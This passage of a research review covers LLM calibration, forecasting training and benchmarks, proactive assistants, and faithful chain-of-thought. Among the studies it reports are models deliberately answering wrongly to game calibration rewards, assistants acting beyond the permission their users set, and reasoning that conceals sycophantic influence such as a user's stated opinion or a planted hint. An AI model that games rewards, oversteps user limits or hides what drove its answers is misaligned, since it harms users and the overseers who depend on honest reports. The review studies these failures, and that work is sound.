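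Their model's confidence still wasn't consistent from one attempt to the next. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%, as it would if the model said 80% for Lyon in one attempt and 70% for Marseille in another. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar questions.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, deal with this by training the model to list several answers at once. Given a feverish, underweight patient who is coughing up blood, it might put tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On a set of medical cases, lists of three diagnoses contained an average of 0.77 correct ones, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, against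 55% for the single-answer model. The list helps a doctor who wants to know what else to test for, but it may be worse for a user who reads only the first answer.

### How far the results apply to leading models

These experiments trained models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Larger models may have better internal signals of uncertainty, but they may also find flaws in a reward more quickly. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models are more prone to giving deliberately wrong answers when the reward covers only calibration.

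The one large commercial model in these comparisons is GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. On five sets of questions, its stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.59. Li and colleagues' small Llama model gave slightly better confidence estimates for GPT-4o's answers, with an error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63. These figures can't represent today's models, partly because the questions are now too easy. A model that gets 97% of them right can look perfectly calibrated by giving 97% as its confidence every time.

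A fair test of a current model would use questions it often gets wrong, on subjects its developers didn't use for calibration training, and would report AUROC and accuracy alongside calibration error. Questions about future events, which some developers also use for training, are also useful because their answers can't be in the training text.

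## Training language models to forecast events

Training on questions about past events, with the outcomes hidden, makes language models better forecasters. In the best-documented case, a small model's Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.215 to 0.190, slightly better than a leading model without the training. Prices on the betting site that supplied the questions were more accurate, scoring 0.151. By July 2026 the best AI systems had roughly matched expert human forecasters on the main public test, but larger models, web search and access to human forecasts explain much of that progress.

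### Why events are harder to learn from

A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, point out that forecasting tests therefore need many questions. Even when a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70% chance, anywhere from 61 to 79 of them could easily happen.

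The same noise affects training, because a reckless forecast of 99% earns a better reward than a forecast of 70% whenever the event occurs. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. They found that rewarding it based on single outcomes failed, while rewarding it for matching the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position worked better. But a simple table of past results did equally well, and the method needs many similar cases, which aren't available for events such as coups.

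Feedback is also slow. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes about 2,000 questions a day, stores a model's forecasts and trains the model as the outcomes arrive. Most researchers save time by using questions that have already resolved and hiding from the model everything published after a chosen date.

The answers can still leak. The outcome may have appeared in the model's original training text, and telling the model to ignore it doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review based on 11 analyses by Metaculus, cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to simulate ignorance of the outcome. A search engine may also reveal later news by giving an article the wrong date.

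Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that in June a researcher collects resolved questions of the form "Will this minister resign by December?" Only questions about ministers who have already resigned will have resolved by then, so the answer to every one is "yes".

### Ten thousand questions from a prediction market

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained an open 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a chance of about 30%. For each question, they picked a random date while trading was open, showed the model news headlines from before that date and asked for a probability.

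The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed. Models trained on trivia and mathematics with that reward alone had learned to give wrong answers on purpose, but a forecasting model only states a probability and can't influence the event. The researchers trained the model on the questions in date order and used each one only once, because repeated passes would have taught it the outcomes. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions that another language model had written from sources such as news articles.

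They tested the result on 1,265 Polymarket questions and took precautions against leakage. Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved. They kept only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, which avoids the problem of the resigning ministers. They also had OpenAI's o3 model look for headlines that revealed later news, and dropped the questions it flagged.

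| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with a different algorithm | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, without this training | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The improvement over the starting model is far too large to be chance. The lead over o1, a much larger model, is less certain, since it was statistically significant only for the version that combined seven forecasts. Combining forecasts improves accuracy by itself because random errors partly cancel, and Turtel and colleagues don't report what o1 or the starting model would have scored if their forecasts had been combined too. The best trained model scored 0.199 after the first 10,000 questions, so the later gain mixes the effects of training on more questions and combining forecasts.

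The model seems to have learned more than caution. If the gap between its forecasts and the outcomes were equally large at every level of probability, better calibration would account for only about 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement in Brier score, because the score squares the gaps. Uneven gaps would raise that share, but probably wouldn't explain the whole improvement.

The researchers also simulated a bet of one share on every question. The trained model made $52 on bets totaling $433, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still make money by knowing something the traders have missed. However, the simulation assumed that anyone could trade within a cent of the last quoted price, which may be out of date in a market with little trading.

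### How a training method can teach overconfidence

A training method can distort a proper scoring rule so that the rule no longer guarantees honest forecasts. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several forecasts on the same question, and training favours those that score better than the group's average. The standard version divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the group's scores, so that every question counts about equally.

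Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model tries forecasts of 85% and 95%. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores better by 0.02. If it doesn't, the lower one scores better by 0.18. Over ten such questions, the higher forecast does better nine times on average, and those nine gains equal its one loss, so training doesn't move the model away from 90%. Dividing each difference by the spread of the two scores makes the gains and the loss the same size. The nine gains then outweigh the one loss, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

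Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the standard version, 39% of forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 8% were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The researchers reduced both problems by penalising unreadable text and missing explanations.

The choice of scoring rule matters less, but it affects what kind of error remains. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five proper scoring rules. They used 7,076 questions drawn from news events for training and 965 others for testing. The table shows two of the five rules.

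| | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier reward | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |

Training improved calibration a lot and discrimination a little. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than before. Part of what they learned may therefore be that most events in news-based questions don't happen. That lesson helped here because a similar share of the training events, 27%, had happened, but it could mislead a model on questions where the share is different.

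The researchers also divided errors into bias, information and noise, following Satopää and colleagues. An hour of training had mainly made people's forecasts less noisy. The model trained with the Brier reward instead improved mostly by using more relevant information, while noise fell more in the model trained with the logarithmic reward. The same contrast appeared when the researchers repeated both runs three times.

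### Learning to search as well as to judge

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative follow-up. It trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to look for news itself and then forecast. The training used 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them forecast on several dates. All the forecast dates fell after the model's public release, so it couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

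The test covered 230 events from March to May 2026. Many had more than two possible outcomes, so the scores are on the 0-to-2 scale. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome it rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Its score also fell on a separate benchmark, FutureX, from 0.612 to 0.528, so the gain wasn't confined to Polymarket.

To separate better searching from better judgement, the researchers saved the articles that the model had found before and after training. They then gave each set to different models, which had to forecast without searching:

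| Forecasting model | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM after training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Better articles lowered the scores by 0.011 to 0.016, while training the GLM model to judge them lowered its score by about 0.06. Roughly four-fifths of its total improvement therefore came from learning to turn evidence into probabilities.

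More than half of that four-fifths may come from the model becoming more cautious. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Without any articles, the untrained model scored worse than that, so its confidence was unjustified, while the trained model scored about 0.771. This improvement without articles accounts for 0.035 of the 0.06. The rest suggests that the model also learned to make better use of the articles.

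GPT-5.6 Terra, given the same articles but not this training, did even better than the trained model. The Polymarket crowd also did much better than the trained model, which on average gave the eventual outcome about two-thirds of the probability the crowd gave it, up from about half before training.

### How ForecastBench compares models with people

All these experiments used past questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It avoids leakage by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. Every two weeks, models receive 250 "market questions" from forecasting sites and 250 "dataset questions" that a program generates from regularly updated figures. One market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and one dataset question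 was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in a given month.

Models are compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Thirty-nine of them took part in a single round, in July 2024. ForecastBench (2025) gave people 200 questions for every set of 1,000 it gave models, and newer models have answered entirely different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

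On a market question, the institute compares the forecaster's squared error with that of the market price. If the price implies 60% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.16. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and beats the market by 0.12, while one who said 60% ties with it. For dataset questions, the institute estimates difficulty from how other forecasters did. It then converts the adjusted scores back to an ordinary Brier scale and gives the two types of question equal weight.

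In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The median member of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

### The parity claim of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably already caught up with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first among them. A test of whether this system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave p = 0.41. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, p was between 0.14 and 0.16.

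These values are consistent with equal accuracy but are far from proving it. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August, so their lead over the market could plausibly be anything from 0.002 to 0.035. The institute warned that its comparison relies on extrapolating from 2024 and becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the randomised tournament described earlier supports its point about teams.

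Results on Metaculus were less favourable to AI. Its professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, three of them by statistically significant margins, and they still led individual bots in May 2026. In the Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal tournament, a bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Many entrants answer only a few questions, however, and the bot was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the tournament's questions.

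The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. Until the questions they cover resolve, the evidence supports at most rough parity on this test.

### Copying the market price

On market questions, entrants to the main ForecastBench competition can see the market's forecast from ten days before their answers are due. Some models repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it saw, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the same number.

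*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries against the market using data up to 11 August. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's best entry and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly better, with leads of 0.022 and 0.017.

The test compared entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, so the claim that 442 entries did worse than the price they saw is too strong. The due-date price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would therefore have scored worse than the newer one. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than the price in the prompt. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because these entrants have tools,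 which is reasonable for any system that can look up prices.

The finding of "none significantly better" leaves open the possibility that some forecasters had an edge. Viewed alone, Cassi's lead has a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters' lead has one of 0.017. Dominus considers these figures fair to use because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, who were the intended comparison from the start, but less well for Cassi, which the institute singled out for doing well on much of the same data. If the 90 or so entries that weren't clearly worse than the market had no real edge, luck alone would be expected to put about two of them significantly ahead, which matches the number that were.

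A forecast close to the market price does not prove that the forecaster copied it. About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any sensible forecaster would roughly agree with the market on those. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

Dataset questions have no market price for AI systems to copy. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these questions by May 2026, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard by July, so copying prices can't explain all the progress. But these questions reward looking up figures and calculating how often something usually happens, which computers do quickly. Results on them are weaker evidence of how well a system would judge an unprecedented diplomatic crisis.

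### How much comes from training

The next table compares how several ways of improving forecasts affect ordinary Brier scores. The questions differ from row to row, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable. Dominus reports the effect of the market price using ForecastBench's 100-point index, which the table converts to Brier scores.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 14-billion-parameter model, then combining forecasts | 0.215 | 0.190 |
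| Training GPT-OSS-120B with the Brier reward | 0.186 | 0.165 |
| Using Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| Breaking each question into smaller ones | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Showing models the market price | 0.235 | 0.102 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped far more than anything else, but models that saw the price would have done slightly better by repeating it. The figures for Gemini and GPT-5 come from Bosse and colleagues, who gave Gemini research that GPT-5 had gathered, so better searching can't explain Gemini's lead. Newer general-purpose models evidently judge evidence better, even without forecasting training.

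The leading systems combine several of these advantages. Cassi's system breaks questions into parts, searches for current news and combines forecasts from several models, so its rank isn't evidence for any one method. Lightning Rod Labs, which also carried out the Polymarket experiment, reports in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that its Foresight-v3 model reached fourth place on ForecastBench, with 67.7 points against the superforecasters' 69.3. The result is encouraging because the questions were live, but we can't tell from a rank how much the training contributed.

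A simpler method may also provide some of the benefit of training. Metaculus found that adjusting bots' probabilities with a simple formula based on their past record improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, nearly as much as training did. In their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) call for comparing the two approaches using the same model, data and amount of computing.

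## Training language models to act without being asked

Training can teach a language model to ask for information it lacks. In the main experiment, on kinds of task it hadn't trained on, a small model recognised what was in 13% of unclear pictures before training and 35% afterwards. With a larger reward for asking, the same model kept asking and rarely answered correctly. There is much less evidence on how to train a model to act at the right moment and within the limits its user has set.

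### Asking, offering and acting

Researchers use the word "proactive" for three behaviours that carry different risks. One is asking for missing information. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who shows a model a photo and asks what is behind the blue blocks. A good reply asks the user to move them.

A model can also offer help that nobody requested. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a separate test despite the similar name, describes a user who has finished preparing for an event and mentions loading the hatchback after work. One model wishes the user a safe drive, while another suggests packing the projector stand and extension cord last so that they come out first.

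A model can also carry out an action by itself. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that adds review sessions to the calendar of someone taking a language class.

A needless question takes the user a few seconds to answer, and the user can ignore unwanted advice. But someone has to notice an unwanted action and undo it, and some actions are irreversible.

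### Finding a problem nobody has pointed out

Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactivity*, built a test called PROBE from 1,000 invented office cases. Each contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents, roughly 80,000 words in all. A few of the documents reveal a pressing problem. The model has to list those documents, describe the problem, choose one of about 25 actions and fill in the details.

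In one case, a finance manager needs data for a valuation report before a meeting on Monday. The supplier has sent the file in a format the manager can't use, and a request for technical support has gone unanswered for three days. One available action is escalating a support request, which requires the ticket number, a reason and a deadline. Some others are plausible but less useful, such as sending colleagues a progress report.

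The search score, F1, combines the share of listed documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that the model lists. Descriptions and actions each receive a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.

| | Search | Describing the problem | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
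| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Pasternak and colleagues describe the best result as 40% success, but some of that 40% may be credit for partly correct actions. GPT-4.1-mini described the problem as well as GPT-5 did, although it listed few of the right documents. It may have read the evidence without listing it, or guessed a likely problem from the description of the person's job. Its low action score suggests that identifying roughly what is wrong isn't enough to fix it.

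When a model understood the problem but still failed to act properly, it had usually left out critical details or got them wrong, and had seldom chosen the wrong action.

The models in the table could read all the documents at once. Three standard agent programs running on GPT-5-mini had to find documents with search tools, and their action scores were only 0.05 to 0.11. GPT-5-mini did nearly as well as GPT-5 when it could read everything. Searching for a problem is hard without knowing what it is, and a real employee's files are often too long to read at once.

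Nobody tested people on the full cases. Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science worked from summaries of about a page. They averaged 0.71 for the problem and 0.67 for the action, but one scored only 0.46 and 0.56, so the intended answer isn't always obvious even when the evidence is short.

Newer models do well at some kinds of initiative and badly at others, though the 2026 tests use different cases from PROBE and so can't measure progress on it. Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models on 198 invented conversations. GPT-5.5 succeeded 75% of the time when it had to combine several details the user had mentioned. When the user had signalled that the task was finished, as in the hatchback example, it offered something useful only 37% of the time. That was the highest score of the 16 models, 14 of which scored below 20%. The researchers examined eight models more closely and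 found that nearly all the failures were polite closing remarks or repetitions of work already done.

People seem to want this kind of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote some replies after seeing the scoring criteria, and raters chose these over its ordinary replies in 80% of 144 comparisons where they had a preference. But the criteria were specific to each conversation and could have pointed the model towards the useful detail, so the result doesn't show that Gemini could have found that detail by itself.

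### Learning to ask for a better view

De Min and colleagues tested 22 models that take text and pictures as input. Their seven scenarios included hidden objects, blurred photos, unfinished sketches and videos that started before the important moment. The model could name the object, say that it didn't know, or make a request such as "move the blocks". After a useful request, the model received a clearer picture and could try again. The researchers removed most pictures that models could recognise without help.

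With clear pictures, the models were right 79.8% of the time on average. In the test, they were right only 17.5% of the time, mainly because they guessed or gave up instead of asking. When open models wrote their own replies instead of choosing from a list, only 1 to 11% of the replies contained a useful request, depending on the model.

Some models asked more often without identifying what they needed. The researchers replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the picture was a sketch. One version of the model LLaVA-NeXT chose the irrelevant requests 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful ones, so it seems to have picked almost any option over saying "I don't know".

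Hints led the models to make more requests but didn't help them much. For example, they made 1.9 more requests per case when told that moving the object in front might reveal what was behind it. Their accuracy rose to 25.8%, about the same as picking at random from the four names offered. In 16% of cases, they kept making requests until they ran out of turns.

Showing models the conversation so far raised the number of requests from 0.5 to 1.8 per case but lowered accuracy by 7 points, because the models tended to repeat earlier requests. Worked examples also led to more requests, and some models copied the answer from the example.

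The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two small models on sketches and cropped photos. A right answer earned 1, a useful request earned a fixed amount $r$, and anything else earned 0. A model with a chance $p$ of naming the object correctly therefore expects

$$\text{answer: } p \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } r$$

and does better to ask whenever $p$ is below $r$. If $r$ is 0.5, it should ask when it is less than 50% sure. If $r$ is 1, no answer can earn more than a request, so the model has no reason ever to answer.

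The table averages accuracy over the two scenarios used in training and the five that were new.

| | Familiar scenarios | New scenarios | Requests per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.4 |
| Trained, request worth 0.5 | 44.5% | 34.6% | 0.9 |
| Trained, request worth 0.75 | 47.8% | 35.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen, clear pictures | 80.8% | 81.3% | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, untrained | 1.3% | 5.8% | 0.3 |
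| Trained, request worth 1 | 45.2% | 38.9% | 3.7 |
| LLaVA, clear pictures | 80.6% | 72.9% | – |

Much of the gain carried over to new scenarios, but unevenly. When blocks hid the objects, Qwen still made only 0.1 to 0.2 requests per case after training and was right 11 to 14% of the time, although it would have been right every time with a clear view.

Some of the improvement may also have come from a greater willingness to answer. On blurred and distorted photos, Qwen's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 52.5% with the lower reward, while its requests rose only from 2.0 to 2.2. Training gave no reward for "I don't know", so a model could score higher by guessing more as well as by making better requests. Offering the trained models irrelevant requests would help separate these two effects.

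When training rewarded a request as much as a right answer, Qwen made 15.1 requests per case. Its accuracy on one set of videos fell to 5.4%, below the 12.4% it scored without training. LLaVA did well with the same reward, so developers can't assume a setting that works for one model will work for another.

### Choosing what to find out

Asking more questions isn't enough if they are the wrong ones. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 in the same material. She gives her name and postcode but doesn't know the order number or which email address she used. An untrained assistant asked her for these details sixteen times and never changed the boots. A trained one looked up her account, found the order and found the right boots.

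The researchers use "horizontal proactivity" for when a model looks for something, such as the account, that the information it already has points to. Vertical proactivity means following up something that only a new finding reveals. For instance, the assistant finds the order through the account, then learns from the order which material to look for.

A need graph sets this out as a diagram. It lists every fact the task requires and draws an arrow from one fact to another if the model can't know to look for the second until it has found the first. For the boots, it would be

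$$\text{account} \rightarrow \text{order} \rightarrow \text{size-8 boots}$$

The account has depth 0, the order depth 1 and the boots depth 2. One score is simply the share of needed facts that the model finds. Another gives deeper facts more weight. If $C_d$ is the share found at depth $d$, then

$$\text{depth-weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_d w_d\,C_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the first three levels. An assistant that finds only the account has found a third of the facts, but its weighted score is 0.5/3 = 0.17. If it also finds the order, the weighted score rises to 0.50.

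Levy and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to choose which question to ask next, using sets of trivia questions whose answers depend on several facts. The model proposed eight possible next questions, and the researchers let it continue from each one to the end. They then trained it to favor the questions that led to the needed evidence sooner. In this experiment, a "question" was usually a search query, so the user didn't have to answer it.

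The trained model found more of the evidence with the same number of questions. On MuSiQue, which has the longest chains of facts, the share of evidence found rose from 78.3% to 89.5%. On the other two sets it rose from 78.4% to 85.5% and from 88.2% to 93.1%. The test questions were new but came from the same collections as the training questions. The model's final answers did not clearly become more accurate.

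The skill carried over to customer service tasks in which another program simulated the customer. Success on retail tasks rose from about 12% to 33%, and the assistant asked fewer questions. Success on airline tasks rose by 6 to 7 percentage points. The size of these gains is uncertain because there were only 25 retail and 17 airline tasks.

Learning when to stop was harder. On MuSiQue practice tasks, a model trained only to choose better questions stopped 99% of the time when it had everything it needed, but it also stopped in 14% of situations where something was missing. Further training reduced these early stops to about 6%, but the model then stopped only 43% of the time when it had everything it needed, compared with 15% for the untrained model.

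### The cost of unwanted initiative

Every case in PROBE contains a problem, so a model never loses points for interfering when nothing is wrong. The count of business changes in the Togo trial had a similar weakness, since owners could earn points for harmful changes. According to *Proactive Service Agents*, a 2026 survey, such measures can miss false alarms, interruptions, manipulation, loss of privacy and irreversible actions.

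Suppose an assistant notices that two meetings clash and could move one of them. If the user wants this, moving it saves her 10 minutes. If she doesn't, putting things right costs her 30 minutes. Asking first takes 2 minutes of her time, after which the assistant does what she wants. If $p$ is the chance that she wants the meeting moved, the expected saving in minutes is

$$\text{act} = 10p - 30(1-p) \qquad \text{ask} = 10p - 2 \qquad \text{wait} = 0$$

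| Chance that she wants it | Act | Ask | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −26 | −1 | 0 |
| 60% | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| 95% | 8 | 7.5 | 0 |

The assistant should wait if the chance that a change is welcome is below 20%, act if it is above about 93%, and ask in between. Suppose it meets 100 clashes, 40 with a 10% chance, 40 with a 60% chance and 20 with a 95% chance. If it always acts, it makes an average of 47 welcome changes but wastes 1,120 minutes overall. If it follows the rule, it makes an average of only 19 welcome changes without asking but saves 320 minutes overall. A measure that counts welcome unprompted actions would rank always acting far above following the rule.

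The rule works only if the assistant is well calibrated. If it is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure, it will act and lose 6 minutes on average, when asking would have saved 4. A question also takes more of the user's time when she is busy. If an interruption would take 8 minutes, asking is never the best choice. The assistant should then act if it is more than 75% sure and otherwise wait, perhaps until she is free to answer.

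Counting only unneeded interventions would be no better, because an assistant that never acts makes none. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), the system Dispider made relatively few unneeded interventions on a set of videos but missed so many useful ones that its F1 score was 1.09%. Training a separate model to judge timing raised F1 by 11.9 points when the instructions specified what help to give, but by only 4.7 points when they described the assistant's general duties, which is closer to real initiative.

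### Timing and permission

Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym to score these choices separately. It has ten scenarios, each lasting 7 to 10 simulated days, with a program playing the user. Some users want to approve every change, while others let the assistant take certain actions on its own. Sometimes the assistant should do nothing because the user no longer needs the help.

To test timing, each scenario includes two tasks that compete for the same time or resource. In one scenario, the user has 20 minutes for buying a computer monitor. Checking the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing the warranty takes 20. The order closes at noon, but the user can add the warranty within 30 days. The assistant earns credit only if it deals with the purchase first and explicitly postpones the warranty.

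The researchers test permission by comparing how far the assistant went with how far the user wanted it to go. The assistant could prepare material, suggest a change or carry it out. The table averages each model's results across the agent programs that ran it.

| | Quality of work (0–100) | Timing | Matched the user's limits | Trust, rated by models (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
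| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.51 |

The assistants' timing was better than their low scores suggest. Across all the models, they chose the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other task only 11% of the time, and they earned no credit if they didn't mention it. The models also ran without their extended reasoning modes. With the highest level of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's timing score in one agent program rose from 10% to 17%, but the model barely improved at respecting the user's limits.

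Models often did too little. When the user wanted the assistant to carry out an action, models made no valid attempt 77% of the time, and even Claude Opus 5 made none 46% of the time. Training a model to be more cautious would therefore make this error more common.

The researchers also asked 30 students and professionals to judge written scenarios. Only 27% of responses accepted correct help that competed with the user's current work. When the assistant did the work overnight, 98% accepted it, even though it needed correcting in the morning. Most people also preferred overnight help to immediate help that would have taken only ten minutes to review and put no deadline at risk.

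Participants cared about permission even when nothing went wrong. In one scenario, the user of the language-class assistant insists on approving every new session. On day 2 the assistant asks first, but on day 4 it adds a suitable session without asking. Across the scenarios, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an assistant first overstepped or ignored the user's wishes. It rose by only 1.27 points when an assistant that had behaved badly began to respect the user's wishes. Participants were reacting to written accounts, and people might be more forgiving of an assistant that had saved them time for months.

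### Who should judge

Model judges are cheap and can assess free text, but they may miss what matters to users. In Proactivity-Gym, they rated Claude Opus 5 highly for trust although it respected the user's limits only about half the time. Across all runs, their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the work but only 0.23 with respect for the user's limits. The 30 human participants reacted much more strongly to a broken limit than the model judges did, although the comparison isn't exact because the two groups judged different interactions.

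The choice of judge can also favour a particular model. Harfi and colleagues compared models on conversations where the user had finished the task. GPT-5.5 led the next-best model by 25.5 points when the judge was GPT-5.4, from the same company, but by only 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 came first with all three judges, so its rank is more reliable than the size of its lead.

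Need graphs and the picture test avoid that bias by scoring against fixed answers. They give the same score no matter who runs them, which makes them well suited to training, but they give credit only for the answers their designers expected. When Levy and colleagues asked two people which of two questions was the better next step, the two agreed with each other on 68% of pairs. One agreed with the researchers' rule on 65% of pairs and the other on 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore score well by learning the rule while asking questions that many people wouldn't choose.

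Users are the best judges of whether they wanted help, but they don't always agree with each other. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) describes PITCH, a test in which participants in real group chats say when an AI should have spoken. It accepts several suitable moments rather than only one. But a person who reads about an interruption doesn't lose any work to it. Developers can learn more about how interruptions affect people by recording which suggestions they accept, ignore or switch off, and which actions they reverse. Those records still won't show harmful actions that nobody notices.

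## Training language models to report their reasoning truthfully

Training can make language models much more likely to say what influenced their answers. In one 2026 experiment, a second model read the first one's reasoning to find answers that a planted hint had changed. It caught 12% of them before the first model's training and 87% afterwards. The method also worked on new subjects and new hints, but hardly helped with hints that warned against an answer. OpenAI reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

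Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can be clear and persuasive but still leave out what determined the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) gives an example from an advice forum. A woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b said yes. When the user added "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?", it said no. Its reasoning noted the user's opinion, then argued that eating the doughnut was rude but minor. A reader would think that this argument, rather than the user's opinion, had determined the answer.

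The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares such reasoning to a defence attorney's case for a conclusion already reached. People also misreport the causes of their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but researchers can rerun a model on the same question with one detail changed to test whether that detail affected its answer.

### The hint test

Researchers usually check whether a model's reasoning leaves something out by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer changes from A to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning includes the hint's influence.

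This version doesn't account for cases in which the model would have chosen C anyway. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked a model the same question twice, with a hint towards a different answer each time. If the model follows both hints, the hints are very probably determining its answer.

Suppose that hints change a model's answers to 30 of 100 questions. In its reasoning, the model reports the hint's effect for 12 of those 30 questions and wrongly reports an effect for 7 of the other 70. Researchers summarise such results in several ways, and the table compares this model with one that reports an effect every time.

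| | This model | Always blames the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Mention rate (share of the 30 changed answers) | 40% | 100% |
| Undetected influence (share of all 100 answers) | 18% | 0% |
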